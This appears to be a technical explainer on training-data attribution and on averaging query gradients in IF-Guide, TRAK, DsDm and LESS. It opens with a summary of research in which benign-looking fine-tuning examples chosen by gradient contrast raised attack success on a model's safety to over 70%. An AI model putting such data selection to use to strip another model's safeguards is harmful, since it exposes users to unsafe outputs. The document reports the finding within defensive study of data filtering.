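Matching the prompts does not fully solve the problem. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 method by Luxi He, Mengzhou Xia and Peter Henderson that subtracts the mean gradient of refusals from the mean gradient of harmful answers to the same instructions. Fine-tuning on the 100 harmless-looking examples it selected raised the success rate of attacks on the model to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. But a disproportionate number of the selected examples were lists, bullet points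 and math questions. Harmful answers probably differ from refusals in format as well as in harm, and the subtraction keeps both differences.

Reddy and colleagues sorted 43,469 unsafe responses into clusters and compared each training example with the clusters' centers, rather than using a contrast or a single mean. They removed the highest-scoring 20% of Tulu 3, a fine-tuning dataset, and trained three small models on the rest. A standard attack succeeded 37% of the time against one of them, Qwen 3 1.7B, compared with 47.7% when the model was trained on the full dataset. All three models resisted this attack better than models trained on data filtered with the 2024 method. The clusters may not be the reason, because the earlier method also differs in using only the first ten tokens of each response.

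### From documents to tokens

The loss on a document is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so the document's score is also a sum of token scores. Let v stand for H⁻¹(ḡ_tox − ḡ_safe). The score of token xⱼ is then

Sⱼ = vᵀ∇ log Pr(xⱼ | earlier tokens).

A token's score is how fast its log-probability rises as the parameters move along v, a direction that makes toxic completions more likely relative to non-toxic ones. Token scores can reveal a short toxic passage that would be lost in the document's total score. If 20 tokens in a document score 1 each and the other 2,000 score −0.01 each, the total is zero.

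Using only one direction v greatly reduces the compute needed to score tokens. One forward pass that also tracks derivatives along v can score every token in a document. Scoring tokens separately for each of 84,000 queries would take 84,000 such passes per document.

In preliminary experiments, Coalson and colleagues found that simply taking the highest-scoring tokens was ineffective. They settled on a longer procedure:

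1. Mark the top 1% of all training tokens as influential.
2. Rank the documents by how many influential tokens they contain and by the sum of those tokens' scores. The rank is the harmonic mean of the two normalized numbers, so a document needs both to be high.
3. Go through the documents in order and select each influential token together with one neighbor on either side. Stop at 20 million tokens, or 2% of the training data.

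These steps are nonlinear, but they start from scores already averaged over the queries, so they don't need a separate score for each query.

The final step is to train a model with the sign of the loss reversed on the selected tokens:

−Σ(unselected) log Pr(xⱼ) + λ Σ(selected) log Pr(xⱼ).

With λ = 0, the selected tokens do not contribute to the loss but remain in the model's context. IF-Guide uses λ = 1, which gives them a weight of −1. An influence score estimates the change per unit of weight, so moving a token's weight from 1 to −1 should have about twice the effect of moving it to 0. This estimate failed for λ above 1, where training became unstable, the models repeated tokens endlessly, and toxicity probability rose above 80%. This is likely because the loss has no lower bound and keeps falling as the probability of a selected token approaches zero.

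### Results after retraining

Coalson and colleagues trained four models from scratch, each on a billion tokens of OpenWebText. The table compares standard training, Detoxify filtering, and IF-Guide.

| Model | Toxicity probability: standard | Detoxify filtering | IF-Guide | Perplexity: standard | IF-Guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 56.0% | 30.4% | 5.4% | 25.84 | 26.77 |
| Pythia-410M | 57.5% | 33.4% | 8.5% | 20.80 | 21.88 |
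| Pythia-1B | 59.1% | 35.7% | 6.5% | 18.74 | 22.22 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 59.3% | 35.0% | 8.5% | 17.83 | 23.01 |

IF-Guide cut toxicity probability by a factor of 6.8 to 10.4 and expected maximum toxicity by a factor of 4.2 to 5.5. Direct preference optimization, which fine-tunes a model on human choices between pairs of completions, left toxicity probability at 33% to 48%. The strongest alternative was reward-augmented decoding, in which a second model steers the choice of each token. Its toxicity probability was 9% to 14% overall, and it did better than IF-Guide on non-toxic prompts, but it slows down every use of the model.

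Larger models lost more fluency. Perplexity rose by 4% for Pythia-160M but by 29% for Llama-3.2-1B, which is more than the 21% that counted as significant damage in the first removal test. The researchers suspect that a billion tokens is too little data for the larger models. When they instead applied the penalty while continuing to train existing models on up to 800 million tokens, perplexity rose by at most 6.5%, and toxicity probability fell by a factor of 3.9 to 10.8.

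IF-Guide used Detoxify both to select the queries and to score the results, which may make the method look more effective than it is. The paper also reports scores from a second classifier, trained to detect implicit toxicity such as stereotyping. On that classifier, toxicity probability for Pythia-1B fell from 56% to 23%, a factor of 2.4, compared with a factor of 9 on Detoxify. Part of the difference may be that implicit toxicity is harder to remove.

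The results with the penalty are also only weak evidence that the scores trace toxicity to its source, because training a model to avoid toxic text should make it less toxic whether or not that text caused the problem. Setting λ = 0 is a better test because it removes the selected tokens from the loss without penalizing them. For Pythia-410M, this lowered toxicity probability from 57.5% to 26.3%, further than Detoxify filtering did. The selected 2% of tokens therefore seem to contribute a good deal of the toxicity.

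### How much the subtraction contributed

Coalson and colleagues also tested a naive variant on Pythia-410M that applied the same penalty to the tokens with the highest plain influence scores. The variant's toxicity probability was 43.4%, compared with 8.5% for the full method. But the variant omits the subtraction, the document ranking and the neighboring tokens, so the comparison does not show how much the subtraction alone contributed.

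Another test suggests that the subtraction may do little unless neighboring tokens are also selected. With the subtraction and document ranking but no neighbors, toxicity probability was 43%, almost the same as for the naive variant. The smaller number of selected tokens does not seem to explain this, because the procedure can select up to 10 million tokens without neighbors, yet selecting only 5 million with neighbors lowered toxicity probability to 28%. Selecting two neighbors on each side instead of one raised it to 45%, perhaps because the penalty then fell on too much harmless text.

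The subtraction may still matter a lot in combination with the neighbors. Testing this would require a run that keeps the neighbors and the document ranking but uses the plain toxic mean. It would also require repeated runs, because the researchers lacked the resources to train each model several times and report no error bars.

The size of the query set made little difference beyond 10,000 queries. Toxicity probability for Pythia-410M was 19% with 1,000 queries, half of them toxic. With 10,000, it was within 2 percentage points of the result for all 84,000.

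### Running time

Scoring a billion training tokens with Llama-3.2-1B takes 145 hours on one NVIDIA H100 processor, according to Coalson and colleagues. The queries are already combined into a single vector, so more averaging cannot reduce this time. Processing the training data in batches and at half precision made the scoring about 2.5 times faster. Combining these changes with the use of a much smaller model, Pythia-160M, as a proxy for the larger one cut the time to 7.5 hours.

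Reddy and colleagues reduce computation further by ignoring curvature and computing gradients only for the last four transformer blocks of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They processed all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3 in about an hour on eight H100s.

The choice of proxy had little effect on the final toxicity in IF-Guide. Using another model's scores instead of the model's own changed toxicity probability by at most 4.5 percentage points. But any two proxies shared only 40% to 52% of their selected tokens, compared with about 2% for random selections of the same size. Quite different sets of tokens can therefore reduce toxicity by much the same amount. Any of these proxies may suit a developer who only wants a less toxic model, but one proxy's selection is not a definitive list of the text responsible.

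Coalson and colleagues consider the method impractical for commercial models with hundreds of billions of parameters and trillions of training tokens. However, scoring a trillion tokens with the small proxy would take about 7,500 H100-hours, which a large developer could easily afford. It is less clear whether such a small proxy would select useful tokens for models that large. The largest model they tested was Pythia-12B, with Pythia-1B, a model one-twelfth the size, as its proxy.

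## TRAK: averaging projected gradients of log-odds

EK-FAC keeps gradients at full size and approximates the curvature matrix to make it manageable. TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced, instead uses random projection to compress each gradient to a few thousand numbers, which makes the curvature matrix small enough to invert directly. Researchers have since used TRAK to select pretraining data and to study robot policies. A developer can average TRAK's query gradients exactly by skipping or postponing its last step, but averaging saves little because the compressed gradients are already small.

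### From a network to a logistic regression

TRAK measures the log-odds of the correct answer, f = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives that answer. With this choice, the usual cross-entropy loss becomes

−log p = log(1 + e^(−f)),

which is the loss of logistic regression. Since 1981, statisticians have had a good formula for how a logistic regression's output changes when they remove one example. TRAK applies it to a neural network in five steps:

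1. Replace f with its linear approximation around the trained parameters, f(z, θ̂) + ∇f(z, θ̂)ᵀ(θ − θ̂). The network becomes a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients ∇f.
2. Multiply every gradient by the same random matrix Π to get k numbers, φ(z) = Πᵀ∇f(z, θ̂). This roughly preserves the dot products between gradients, which are all the regression needs.
3. Give training example i the score φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ(1 − pᵢ) for query z. Here φᵢ is the example's projected gradient, Φ is the matrix with one such row per training example, and pᵢ is the probability of the example's correct answer.
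4. Repeat this for M models, each trained on a different random subset of the data, and average the results.
5. Apply a soft threshold λ, which moves every score toward zero by λ and sets scores smaller than λ to zero.

The first step would fail if f were the log-probability, because the loss would be −f and its linear approximation would have no curvature and no minimum. When f is the log-odds, the loss is a curved function of f, and only f is approximated as linear.

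The match with logistic regression is exact for a single choice among answers, but not for a text of several tokens. For language models, Park and colleagues define f as the sum of the log-odds of the tokens to be predicted. Log-odds of 0 and 0 have the same sum as 3 and −3, but the total losses are 1.4 and 3.1, so f alone does not determine the loss.

TRAK scores already follow the sign convention used here. The slope of the loss with respect to f is −(1 − pᵢ), so the training gradient is −(1 − pᵢ)∇f(zᵢ), and its minus sign cancels the one in −qᵀH⁻¹g. Only the general influence formula quoted in the TRAK paper needs its sign reversed.

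Park and colleagues simplified the 1981 formula by testing the effect of its terms. For a classifier of cats and dogs, the simplified formula's scores had a correlation of 0.499 with the outputs of retrained models. Leaving out (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ cut the correlation to 0.056, and leaving out 1 − pᵢ cut it to 0.391. They dropped the formula's weighting of the training examples because including it lowered the correlation to 0.403.

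### One mean query gradient for each model

Before the threshold, the score of training example i is

[(1/M) Σₘ φₘ(z)ᵀ(ΦₘᵀΦₘ)⁻¹φₘ,ᵢ] × [(1/M) Σₘ (1 − pₘ,ᵢ)],

where m numbers the models. The query appears only in φₘ(z), its projected gradient under each model. The developer can therefore replace φₘ(z) with the mean of the projected gradients of all her queries and get the mean of their scores. She could also use the gradient of some other measurement here, although log-odds, log-probabilities and probabilities weight the prompts differently.

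Projection is also linear, so she can average the full gradients first and project only the mean. Projecting a gradient to 4,000 numbers with a dense matrix takes about 8,000 operations per parameter, while computing the gradient of a 512-token text takes about 3,000. With 440 queries, averaging first saves 439 projections per model, though she still has to project every training gradient.

She cannot average these gradients across models. Each model has its own parameters and its own random matrix, so the third number in one model's projected gradient does not correspond to the third number in another's. An ensemble of 10 models therefore needs 10 mean query gradients. When Park and colleagues combined the models at an earlier step, by averaging their matrices of dot products between gradients and scoring once, the correlation for the cat and dog classifier fell from 0.499 to 0.120.

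### Soft-thresholding breaks the identity

Suppose the threshold λ is 2 and the developer has two queries. The table shows three training examples.

| Training example | Scores on the two queries | Mean score | Threshold each, then average | Average, then threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 and 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0 and 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| c | 4 and −2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Thresholding each query's scores before averaging ranks b above a, although a has the higher mean. It also ties c with a, because the threshold sets c's negative score to zero and halves its positive one. Thresholding after averaging keeps the right order.

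The distortion can be much larger with more prompts. If one training example scores 1.5 on each of 100 prompts, and another scores 20 on one prompt and zero on the rest, their true means are 1.5 and 0.2. Thresholding before averaging changes these means to 0 and 0.18.

Park and colleagues included the threshold because a single prediction of an image classifier seems to depend on few training examples, so most small scores are probably noise. For ImageNet, they chose λ separately for each query so that 1,000 scores stayed nonzero. The threshold didn't help on either of their binary classification tasks. It is even harder to justify for an average over many prompts, which may depend on far more training data than any one prompt does. A developer who only wants a ranking can leave it out, since a threshold applied to the mean scores never reverses the order of two examples.

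### What averaging saves when the gradients are small

The table compares EK-FAC with one TRAK model for the earlier case of 440 queries, 5 million training examples and a billion parameters, with k set to 4,000. Compute is measured in training gradients.

| Item | EK-FAC | TRAK |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for 440 query gradients | 1.76 TB | 7 MB |
| Memory for their mean | 4 GB | 16 KB |
| Compute for one inverse-Hessian-vector product | 13 | 0.00001 |
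| Compute for all dot products with separate queries | 1.4 million | 6 |

Averaging the queries saves almost no time or storage in TRAK, because most of both goes to training the models, computing 5 million training gradients for each one, and storing and reading the results. The projected gradients take up 80 GB per model, or 800 GB for 10 models.

The 96% of query time that *LoRIF* reports for loading gradients comes from a test of its baseline, LoGRA, which also projects gradients but stores many more numbers for each one. LoGRA took 211 seconds to score 233,000 training texts for 1,000 queries on a small GPT-2 model. Averaging the queries could save at most the other 4%, or about 8 seconds. The developer still needs to process the queries together, because 1,000 separate passes over the stored gradients would take more than two days.

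She could store fewer numbers, but accuracy would fall. Storing four times as many raised LoGRA's average correlation with retraining from 0.21 to 0.31. EK-FAC reached 0.39 but took 20 hours.

LoRIF, the method the paper proposes, makes the stored gradients smaller without reducing the projection dimension. It treats each layer's projected gradient as a matrix and stores two vectors whose outer product approximates it. When Reddy and colleagues used LoRIF to trace unsafe responses, it cut the numbers stored per layer from 1,024 to 64. In the GPT-2 test, it reduced loading about fortyfold and the total time to 11 seconds. An approximation to the curvature that needs less computation reduced the total time to 7 seconds. On a 70-billion-parameter model, LoRIF used about a fifth of LoGRA's storage and time, and the training examples it found were more useful, as measured by how much one extra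 training step on them raised the probability of the query's answer.

When loading is this fast, arithmetic takes about half the time, so averaging can save a larger share of a much smaller total. The developer should average the uncompressed queries and, as with EK-FAC, leave the mean uncompressed.

### The linear datamodeling score and the average behavior

Park and colleagues also introduced the most common accuracy test for attribution methods, the linear datamodeling score. They drew 100 random halves of the training set, trained five models on each and recorded the models' average output on every query. The predicted output for a half is the sum of its training examples' influence scores. For each query, they computed the rank correlation between the 100 predicted and actual outputs, and averaged the correlations over 2,000 queries. ASTRA's correlations with retraining come from the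 same kind of test.

TRAK scored 0.27 on the CIFAR-10 image dataset with 20 trained models, compared with 0.20 for fitting attribution scores directly to the outputs of 5,000 retrained models. On a question-answering task for the language model BERT, TRAK scored 0.42 with 10 models, while influence functions scored 0.11. The influence-function baseline used only the network's last layer, so this gap does not show that TRAK beats EK-FAC.

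A high score does not guarantee good predictions of an average over queries. The table below gives the outputs for four training subsets and two queries.

| Subset | Query 1: actual | Query 1: predicted | Query 2: actual | Query 2: predicted | Mean: actual | Mean: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 4.5 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3.5 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
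| D | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 3 |

The predictions rank the subsets perfectly for each query, so the linear datamodeling score is 1. But they rank the mean outputs in exactly the wrong order, a correlation of −1, because they are too small for the first query and too large for the second. These scaling errors don't affect the rank correlation for either query, but they distort the sum when the developer adds the predictions together.

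The test can also be too pessimistic. Suppose the actual outputs for 100 queries rise and fall together, and each query's predictions contain an independent error with nine times the variance of those outputs. The ordinary correlation is then about 0.32 for a single query and 0.96 for the mean. Averaging would help much less if the queries shared the error, as they do when a training example's estimated parameter shift is wrong.

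A developer who cares about the average should average each retrained model's outputs over her prompts, then correlate these averages with the predictions from the mean scores. This needs no extra training, but it gives her one correlation instead of 2,000 to average. With 100 subsets, chance can easily move that correlation by 0.1.

Removing data and retraining also tests the effect on an average. Park and colleagues took 50 facts that a 300-million-parameter language model had learned from a set of 1.56 million short texts. They removed the 500 texts with the highest TRAK scores for each fact, 17,914 distinct texts in all, and retrained. Accuracy on the 50 facts fell by 34%. It fell by 12% when they removed every text that stated one of the facts, and by 10% when they chose texts by shared words.

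That experiment measured an average but selected the texts fact by fact. By the linear estimate, removing the 17,914 texts with the highest mean scores would lower the mean log-odds further. It might lower accuracy less, because many of the removals could affect mainly a few facts that the model would already get wrong, whereas selecting texts for each fact spreads the removals across facts.

### DsDm: choosing data by mean score

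*DsDm* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024) uses TRAK to choose pretraining data for the best average performance on a set of target questions. It estimates how much training on each candidate text would change the model's loss on each target. It then averages these estimates over the targets and keeps the texts with the lowest averages, which should reduce the loss most. In the convention used here, those texts have the highest mean scores for minus the loss.

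The candidates were 217 million pieces of web text, each 1,024 tokens long. One target task, SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, had 23,107 target examples. Storing a separate score for every pair of candidate and target example would take about 20 TB, while the mean scores take less than 1 GB. So averaging saves a lot of space if the developer would otherwise keep all the scores, though it saves little on the gradients. Without a threshold, she can average the projected gradients first and never compute the separate scores.

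Engstrom and colleagues trained 125-million-parameter models on the selected texts and tested them on held-out questions from four tasks. DsDm did best on three tasks and tied with a rival method for best on the fourth. The DsDm models performed at least as well as a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with ten times the compute on randomly selected data. Performance dropped as they selected a larger share of the candidates, which is expected if the mean scores rank the texts well. Two common methods that select text resembling the target task did not consistently beat random selection.

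The texts with the best scores often looked unhelpful. For SQuAD, they included a garbled dictionary entry and an advertisement containing a question, while the rival methods selected encyclopedic prose. A developer who judged the scores by reading the top texts would probably have preferred the encyclopedic prose, even though training on it produced worse models.

For general-purpose training, the researchers targeted an equal mix of SQuAD, trivia questions and a task of predicting the last word of a passage. The equal weights matter because a plain average over all the target examples would give SQuAD 87% of the weight. On 15 other benchmarks, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the selected data matched the average accuracy of a model trained with twice the compute on random data. The gains were uneven, with accuracy rising from 7.5% to 15.6% on questions about news articles but falling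 from 44.9% to 42.3% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations. Targeting only the last-word task made models worse at world knowledge than random selection did.

DsDm computed the scores with four 125-million-parameter models and used those scores to select data for larger models. By the usual rule of thumb, computing gradients for all the candidates on four such models would take about 6.7 × 10²⁰ operations, more than three times as many as training the 1.3-billion-parameter model. DsDm therefore saves compute only if the final model is considerably larger than that or the developer reuses the stored gradients for several selections. The experiments do not show whether scores from such small models would select good data for today's much larger ones.

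### Which approximations hold

Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, calculated how much error each of TRAK's main approximations introduces. They compared a query identical to the training example with a query unrelated to any training data, the two extremes. The table gives the typical size of each quantity, omitting constants and slowly growing factors. N is the number of training examples, P is the number of parameters, and B is the length of the vector of true parameters. The analysis assumes B is large.

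| Quantity | Identical query | Unrelated query |
|---|---|---|
| True effect of removing the example | B²/N | B/N |
| Error from linearizing the network | up to B²/N | up to B/N |
| Error from the leave-one-out formula | up to B²/N^1.5 | up to B/N^1.5 |
| Score after projection to k numbers | (B²/N)(k/P) | (B/N)√(k/P) |

The leave-one-out formula's error becomes negligible as the training set grows. Linearizing is much less accurate, with an error that can be as large as the effect being estimated. Strong influences still score well above weak ones, so TRAK can find the most influential examples even though it gets their exact order and the sizes of their scores wrong.

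Projection can destroy this separation because it shrinks strong scores more than weak ones. After projection, the ratio between them is B√(k/P), so k has to be much larger than P/B² to keep them apart. Tong and colleagues checked this in a simulated three-class problem with 200 parameters. They divided the 5th-percentile score for identical queries by the 95th-percentile score for unrelated ones. This ratio was 1.66 for the true effects and 1.49 after linearizing. It fell to 1.11 when k was half the number of parameters and to 0.42 when k was a tenth, where many strong influences scored below weak ones.

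Real uses of TRAK compress gradients far more than the simulation did. In the experiment on 50 facts, k was 4,000 for 300 million parameters, a ratio of 1 to 75,000. The proofs do not cover that case because they require fewer parameters than training examples, though a preliminary analysis of larger models, with a penalty on large parameters, suggests the same scaling. Removing the texts that TRAK found did lower accuracy, so the separation can persist at this higher compression.

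The evidence on how large k should be is mixed. Park and colleagues found that the linear datamodeling score first rose with k and then fell, perhaps because a small k also suppresses noise. In *LoRIF*, larger projections kept improving the scores. The results probably differ because LoRIF and LoGRA add a damping term to the curvature matrix, while TRAK limits noise only through projection.

Averaging over models helps because the random errors in weak scores partly cancel. According to Tong and colleagues, the requirement on k then applies to M × k instead, at least when the developer averages complete scores. TRAK averages 1 − pᵢ separately from the rest of the score, which leaves an error that more models do not remove, but this error doesn't close the gap between strong and weak influences.

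The theory treats one query at a time, but its scaling suggests how averaging over queries would affect the scores. If weak scores are independent across 100 prompts and equally likely to be positive or negative, their mean is about a tenth of their usual size. A training example that strongly influences more than 10 of the prompts then stands out better in the mean than for a single prompt. An example that strongly influences only one prompt becomes harder to find. Averaging would help less for prompts that share a template, because their weak scores would be correlated.

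Errors in the size of scores matter more for a mean than for a single query. If linearizing inflated every score by the same factor, the ranking by mean score would stay the same, but projection shrinks scores unevenly. With k at a quarter of the number of parameters, it shrinks strong scores by a factor of four and weak ones by a factor of two, so weak influences count twice as much in the mean, relative to strong ones, as they should.

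## LESS: averaging within subtasks, then taking cosines and a maximum

EK-FAC influence and TRAK estimate how a trained model would differ if one training example had more weight. LESS (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) estimates only how much a few training steps on the example would change the measurement. It uses no inverse Hessian, so averaging the query gradients saves only comparisons between short vectors. LESS averages them only within each subtask of a benchmark, then takes cosines and a maximum, neither of which commutes with averaging.

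Xia and colleagues designed LESS for instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a model on instructions paired with good answers. A developer supplies a few examples of a task, and LESS picks the training examples that should help the model most with it.

### One training step instead of an inverse Hessian

Let q be the gradient of the loss on a query and g the training gradient of an example. With plain gradient descent and step size η, one step on the example moves the parameters by −ηg. This lowers the query's loss by about

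η qᵀg.

A positive value means the example lowers the loss and so raises the log-probability of the query's answer, which matches the sign convention used here. The formula comes from TracIn (2020) and has the form of an influence score with the step size in place of the inverse Hessian. It ignores how later training on the rest of the data might strengthen or undo the step.

Training uses each example once per epoch, or pass through the data, so LESS adds up the estimates from the model at the end of each epoch, weighting each by that epoch's average learning rate. Those models depend on the training data the developer is trying to choose, so LESS takes them from a warm-up run of four epochs on a random 5% of the candidates.

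The warm-up uses LoRA, which trains small adapter matrices and leaves the model's original weights fixed. For Llama-2-7B, the adapters have 135 million parameters, less than 2% of the model. LESS computes gradients only for the adapters and, like TRAK, uses random projection to compress them, reducing each gradient to 8,192 numbers.

Fine-tuning usually uses the Adam optimizer instead of plain gradient descent. Adam replaces g with an update Γ, which is a running average of past gradients divided, parameter by parameter, by the square root of a running average of their squares. LESS takes both averages from the warm-up and updates them with the example's gradient g. Because g appears in both the numerator and the denominator, Γ is not linear in g. The developer can still average her query gradients, because LESS applies the Adam adjustment only to the training gradients. The query gradient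 needs no adjustment because it describes how the loss responds to a step, regardless of which optimizer produced the step.

The division compensates slightly for the missing inverse Hessian by shrinking the step for parameters with large gradients, but it treats every parameter separately. When Xia and colleagues ran the warm-up on all the candidates, models trained on data selected with plain gradients averaged 49.7 across three benchmarks, and using Adam updates raised that modestly to 50.5. Random selection averaged 46.0.

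### The order of operations

LESS scores a training example in four steps:

1. At each of the four checkpoints, average the projected query gradients within each subtask, such as one school subject.
2. Take the cosine between each mean query gradient and the example's projected update Γ.
3. Multiply each cosine by the average learning rate of its epoch and add up the four results, which gives one score per subtask.
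4. Keep the highest of the subtask scores.

If q̄ᵢⱼ is the mean query gradient of subtask j at checkpoint i, the result is

score of z = maxⱼ Σᵢ ηᵢ cos(q̄ᵢⱼ, Γᵢ(z)).

The projection, the average and the sum over checkpoints are all linear. The cosine is a dot product, which is linear in the query gradient, divided by the lengths of the two vectors. Dividing by the length of Γ scales all of a training example's scores at that checkpoint by the same factor, so it does not interfere with averaging over queries. Dividing by the length of the query gradient is nonlinear, and so is the maximum.

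Xia and colleagues averaged very few queries:

| Benchmark | Subtasks | Queries per subtask | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 57 subjects | 5 | 285 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 23 tasks | 3 | 69 |
| TyDiQA (questions about a passage) | 9 languages | 1 | 9 |

For TyDiQA, the mean query gradient is the gradient of one query. For MMLU, averaging cuts the comparisons per training example from 285 to 57 at each checkpoint. This saves almost no computation, because comparing all 285 queries with 270,000 training examples at four checkpoints takes only about 5 trillion operations, roughly as many as computing the gradient of a single 120-token text on a 7-billion-parameter model. Computing the training gradients took 48 hours on one A100 processor, while the selection took less than a minute. The stored gradients take up 17.7 GB, and the developer can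 reuse them for any new task.

### Why LESS uses cosines

LESS defines the loss on an answer as the average loss over its tokens. Xia and colleagues found that longer answers have gradients with smaller norms under this definition, presumably because the gradients of different tokens partly cancel. Dot products therefore favor short answers. The table shows the results of selecting data for Llama-2-7B with each measure. For comparison, answers in randomly selected data averaged 105 tokens.

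| Benchmark | Score: random | Score: dot product | Score: cosine | Answer length: dot product | Answer length: cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 | 47.3 | 50.2 | 11 | 15 |
| TyDiQA | 52.7 | 52.3 | 56.2 | 20 | 44 |
| BBH | 38.9 | 37.4 | 41.5 | 19 | 101 |

On two of the three benchmarks, selecting with dot products was worse than selecting at random. Princeton University's plain-language account of the method, *Using LESS Data to Tune Models* (2024), attributes this to scoring whole sequences when only some of their tokens are useful. Scoring tokens separately required too much computation for LESS. IF-Guide later made it feasible by using one averaged direction for all queries.

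### Cosine and averaging do not commute

Suppose two queries have gradients (10, 0) and (0, 1), and two training examples have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1). All four are loss gradients, so a positive score again means that training on the example lowers the query's loss. The mean query gradient is (5, 0.5).

| Score | Training gradient (1, 0) | Training gradient (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the two dot products | 5 | 0.5 |
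| Dot product with the mean gradient | 5 | 0.5 |
| Mean of the two cosines | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cosine with the mean gradient | 0.995 | 0.100 |

The dot products necessarily agree, but the cosines differ because they measure different things. The cosine with the mean gradient ranks training examples by how much each lowers the average loss for a parameter step of fixed length. The first example scores much higher because the first query's loss is ten times as sensitive.

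The cosine with a single query measures how much a training step reduces that query's loss, as a fraction of the largest reduction possible with a step of the same length. Averaging the cosines gives both queries equal weight, so the two training examples tie.

A developer who wants to explain the average log-probability of harmful answers over 100 prompts should therefore use the mean gradient. Averaging the cosines makes more sense if the lengths of the query gradients reflect incidental differences. With a per-token loss, for instance, a few one-word answers could dominate the mean gradient just because they are short. But averaging the cosines also gives equal weight to queries that hardly respond to training, so a gradient of length 0.001 counts as much as one of length 10.

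Scaling only the training gradients to unit length corrects for the length of the training examples without changing the weights of the queries. Within one subtask at one checkpoint, this gives the same ranking as the LESS formula. Also scaling the mean query gradient affects the ranking only when LESS sums over checkpoints or compares subtasks.

In either case, she loses information about the size of the effect. In plain gradient descent, making a training gradient ten times as long moves the parameters ten times as far but doesn't change its cosine. Summing the cosines over a group of examples therefore doesn't estimate the effect of removing the group.

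The published formula and code for LESS average at different points. The selection script released by Princeton Natural Language Processing computes a dot product for every pair of query and training example, sums over checkpoints, and then averages within each subtask. If the stored gradients already have unit length, these dot products are cosines, so the script averages cosines, while the formula takes the cosine with the mean gradient. The two procedures agree for TyDiQA, because it has one query per language, but can differ for MMLU and BBH.

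The difference can change which subtask gives the maximum. If the five queries of one MMLU subject have gradients at right angles, the mean of their unit vectors has length 0.45, so no training example can have a mean cosine above 0.45. If the five gradients of another subject point the same way, the limit is 1. The code therefore favors subjects whose query gradients point in similar directions, while the formula rescales every mean to the same length.

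### Order rules in Bergson

Bergson supports both dot products and cosines. Its documentation explains which operations can apply to one side of the comparison and which must apply to both. These rules and the algebra above determine which operations can come after averaging.

| Operation on the query gradients | When to apply it |
|---|---|
| Random projection | Before or after averaging |
| Multiplication by a curvature matrix | Before or after averaging |
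| Division by fixed optimizer statistics | Before or after averaging, but before projection |
| Scaling each query gradient to unit length | Before averaging |
| Scaling the mean query gradient to unit length | After averaging |

Correcting only the query gradient for curvature is enough for dot products. Cosines also require correcting the training gradients, which would otherwise be divided by the wrong lengths.

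The third row departs from the documentation, which requires this division before averaging. Once the library has fixed the factors, the division is linear, so it can come before or after averaging. In LESS, the division is nonlinear because each training example's own gradient changes the factors, but this affects only the training gradients. The division must still come before projection, because projection mixes the parameters together.

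Bergson's `reduce` command computes the gradients of a set of queries and saves only their mean or sum. The `score` command then computes each training gradient, compares it with the saved vector and discards it, so the library never stores the training gradients. Both commands need the same model configuration, projection size and optimizer scaling, or the coordinates of the saved vector and the training gradients will not correspond. In a newer version of the documentation, averaging is an option of `build`, which otherwise saves every gradient. The `score` command can also average saved query gradients.

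If the developer averages her query gradients first and then runs `score` with unit-length vectors, she gets cosines with the mean gradient, which are 0.995 and 0.100 in the example. To get 0.5 and 0.5, she can save the query gradients separately, compute a cosine for each and average the cosines. The newer documentation also shows a `build` command set to both average gradients and scale them to unit length, without specifying which happens first. She can find out by running it on a few queries whose gradients differ greatly in length.

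### Training on the selected 5%

For each benchmark, Xia and colleagues selected 5% of about 270,000 examples from four public instruction datasets. They then fine-tuned three models on the selections.

| Model | Benchmark | No tuning | Random 5% | LESS 5% | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | MMLU | 45.6 | 46.5 | 50.2 | 51.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | TyDiQA | 46.4 | 52.7 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | BBH | 38.3 | 38.9 | 41.5 | 43.2 |
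| Llama-2-13B | MMLU | 55.3 | 53.4 | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | TyDiQA | 53.1 | 53.0 | 54.6 | 54.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | BBH | 46.2 | 47.0 | 50.6 | 50.8 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 62.4 | 60.0 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| Mistral-7B | TyDiQA | 49.6 | 56.9 | 60.3 | 57.7 |
| Mistral-7B | BBH | 54.9 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 53.0 |

LESS beat random selection in all nine comparisons, by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and beat training on all the data in five. Some of the five wins were small. For Llama-2-13B on TyDiQA, the margin was 0.3 points, and the LESS results had a standard deviation of 0.3 over three runs. On MMLU, the two stronger models did best without any instruction tuning. Training directly on the queries did worse than LESS in eight of the nine cases.

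The warm-up seems to matter. Models trained on the selected data averaged 49.3 across the benchmarks with the standard warm-up and 46.2 without it, which is hardly better than random selection. The version without a warm-up had no Adam statistics, so it also had to use plain gradients. But using plain instead of Adam gradients made little difference in the other test, which suggests that this explains only part of the drop. Using one checkpoint from the warm-up instead of four gave 47.8.

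Xia and colleagues argue that LESS finds data that requires the same kind of reasoning as the queries. For a Bengali question about a passage, it selected an English question about a passage, while two rival methods selected Bengali texts from unrelated tasks. Answer format could also explain much of this. For MMLU, where the answer is a single letter, LESS mostly selected from a dataset of conventional language tasks, and the selected answers averaged 15 tokens. That would fit Kim and colleagues' finding that gradients depend strongly on format.

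### Taking the maximum over subtasks

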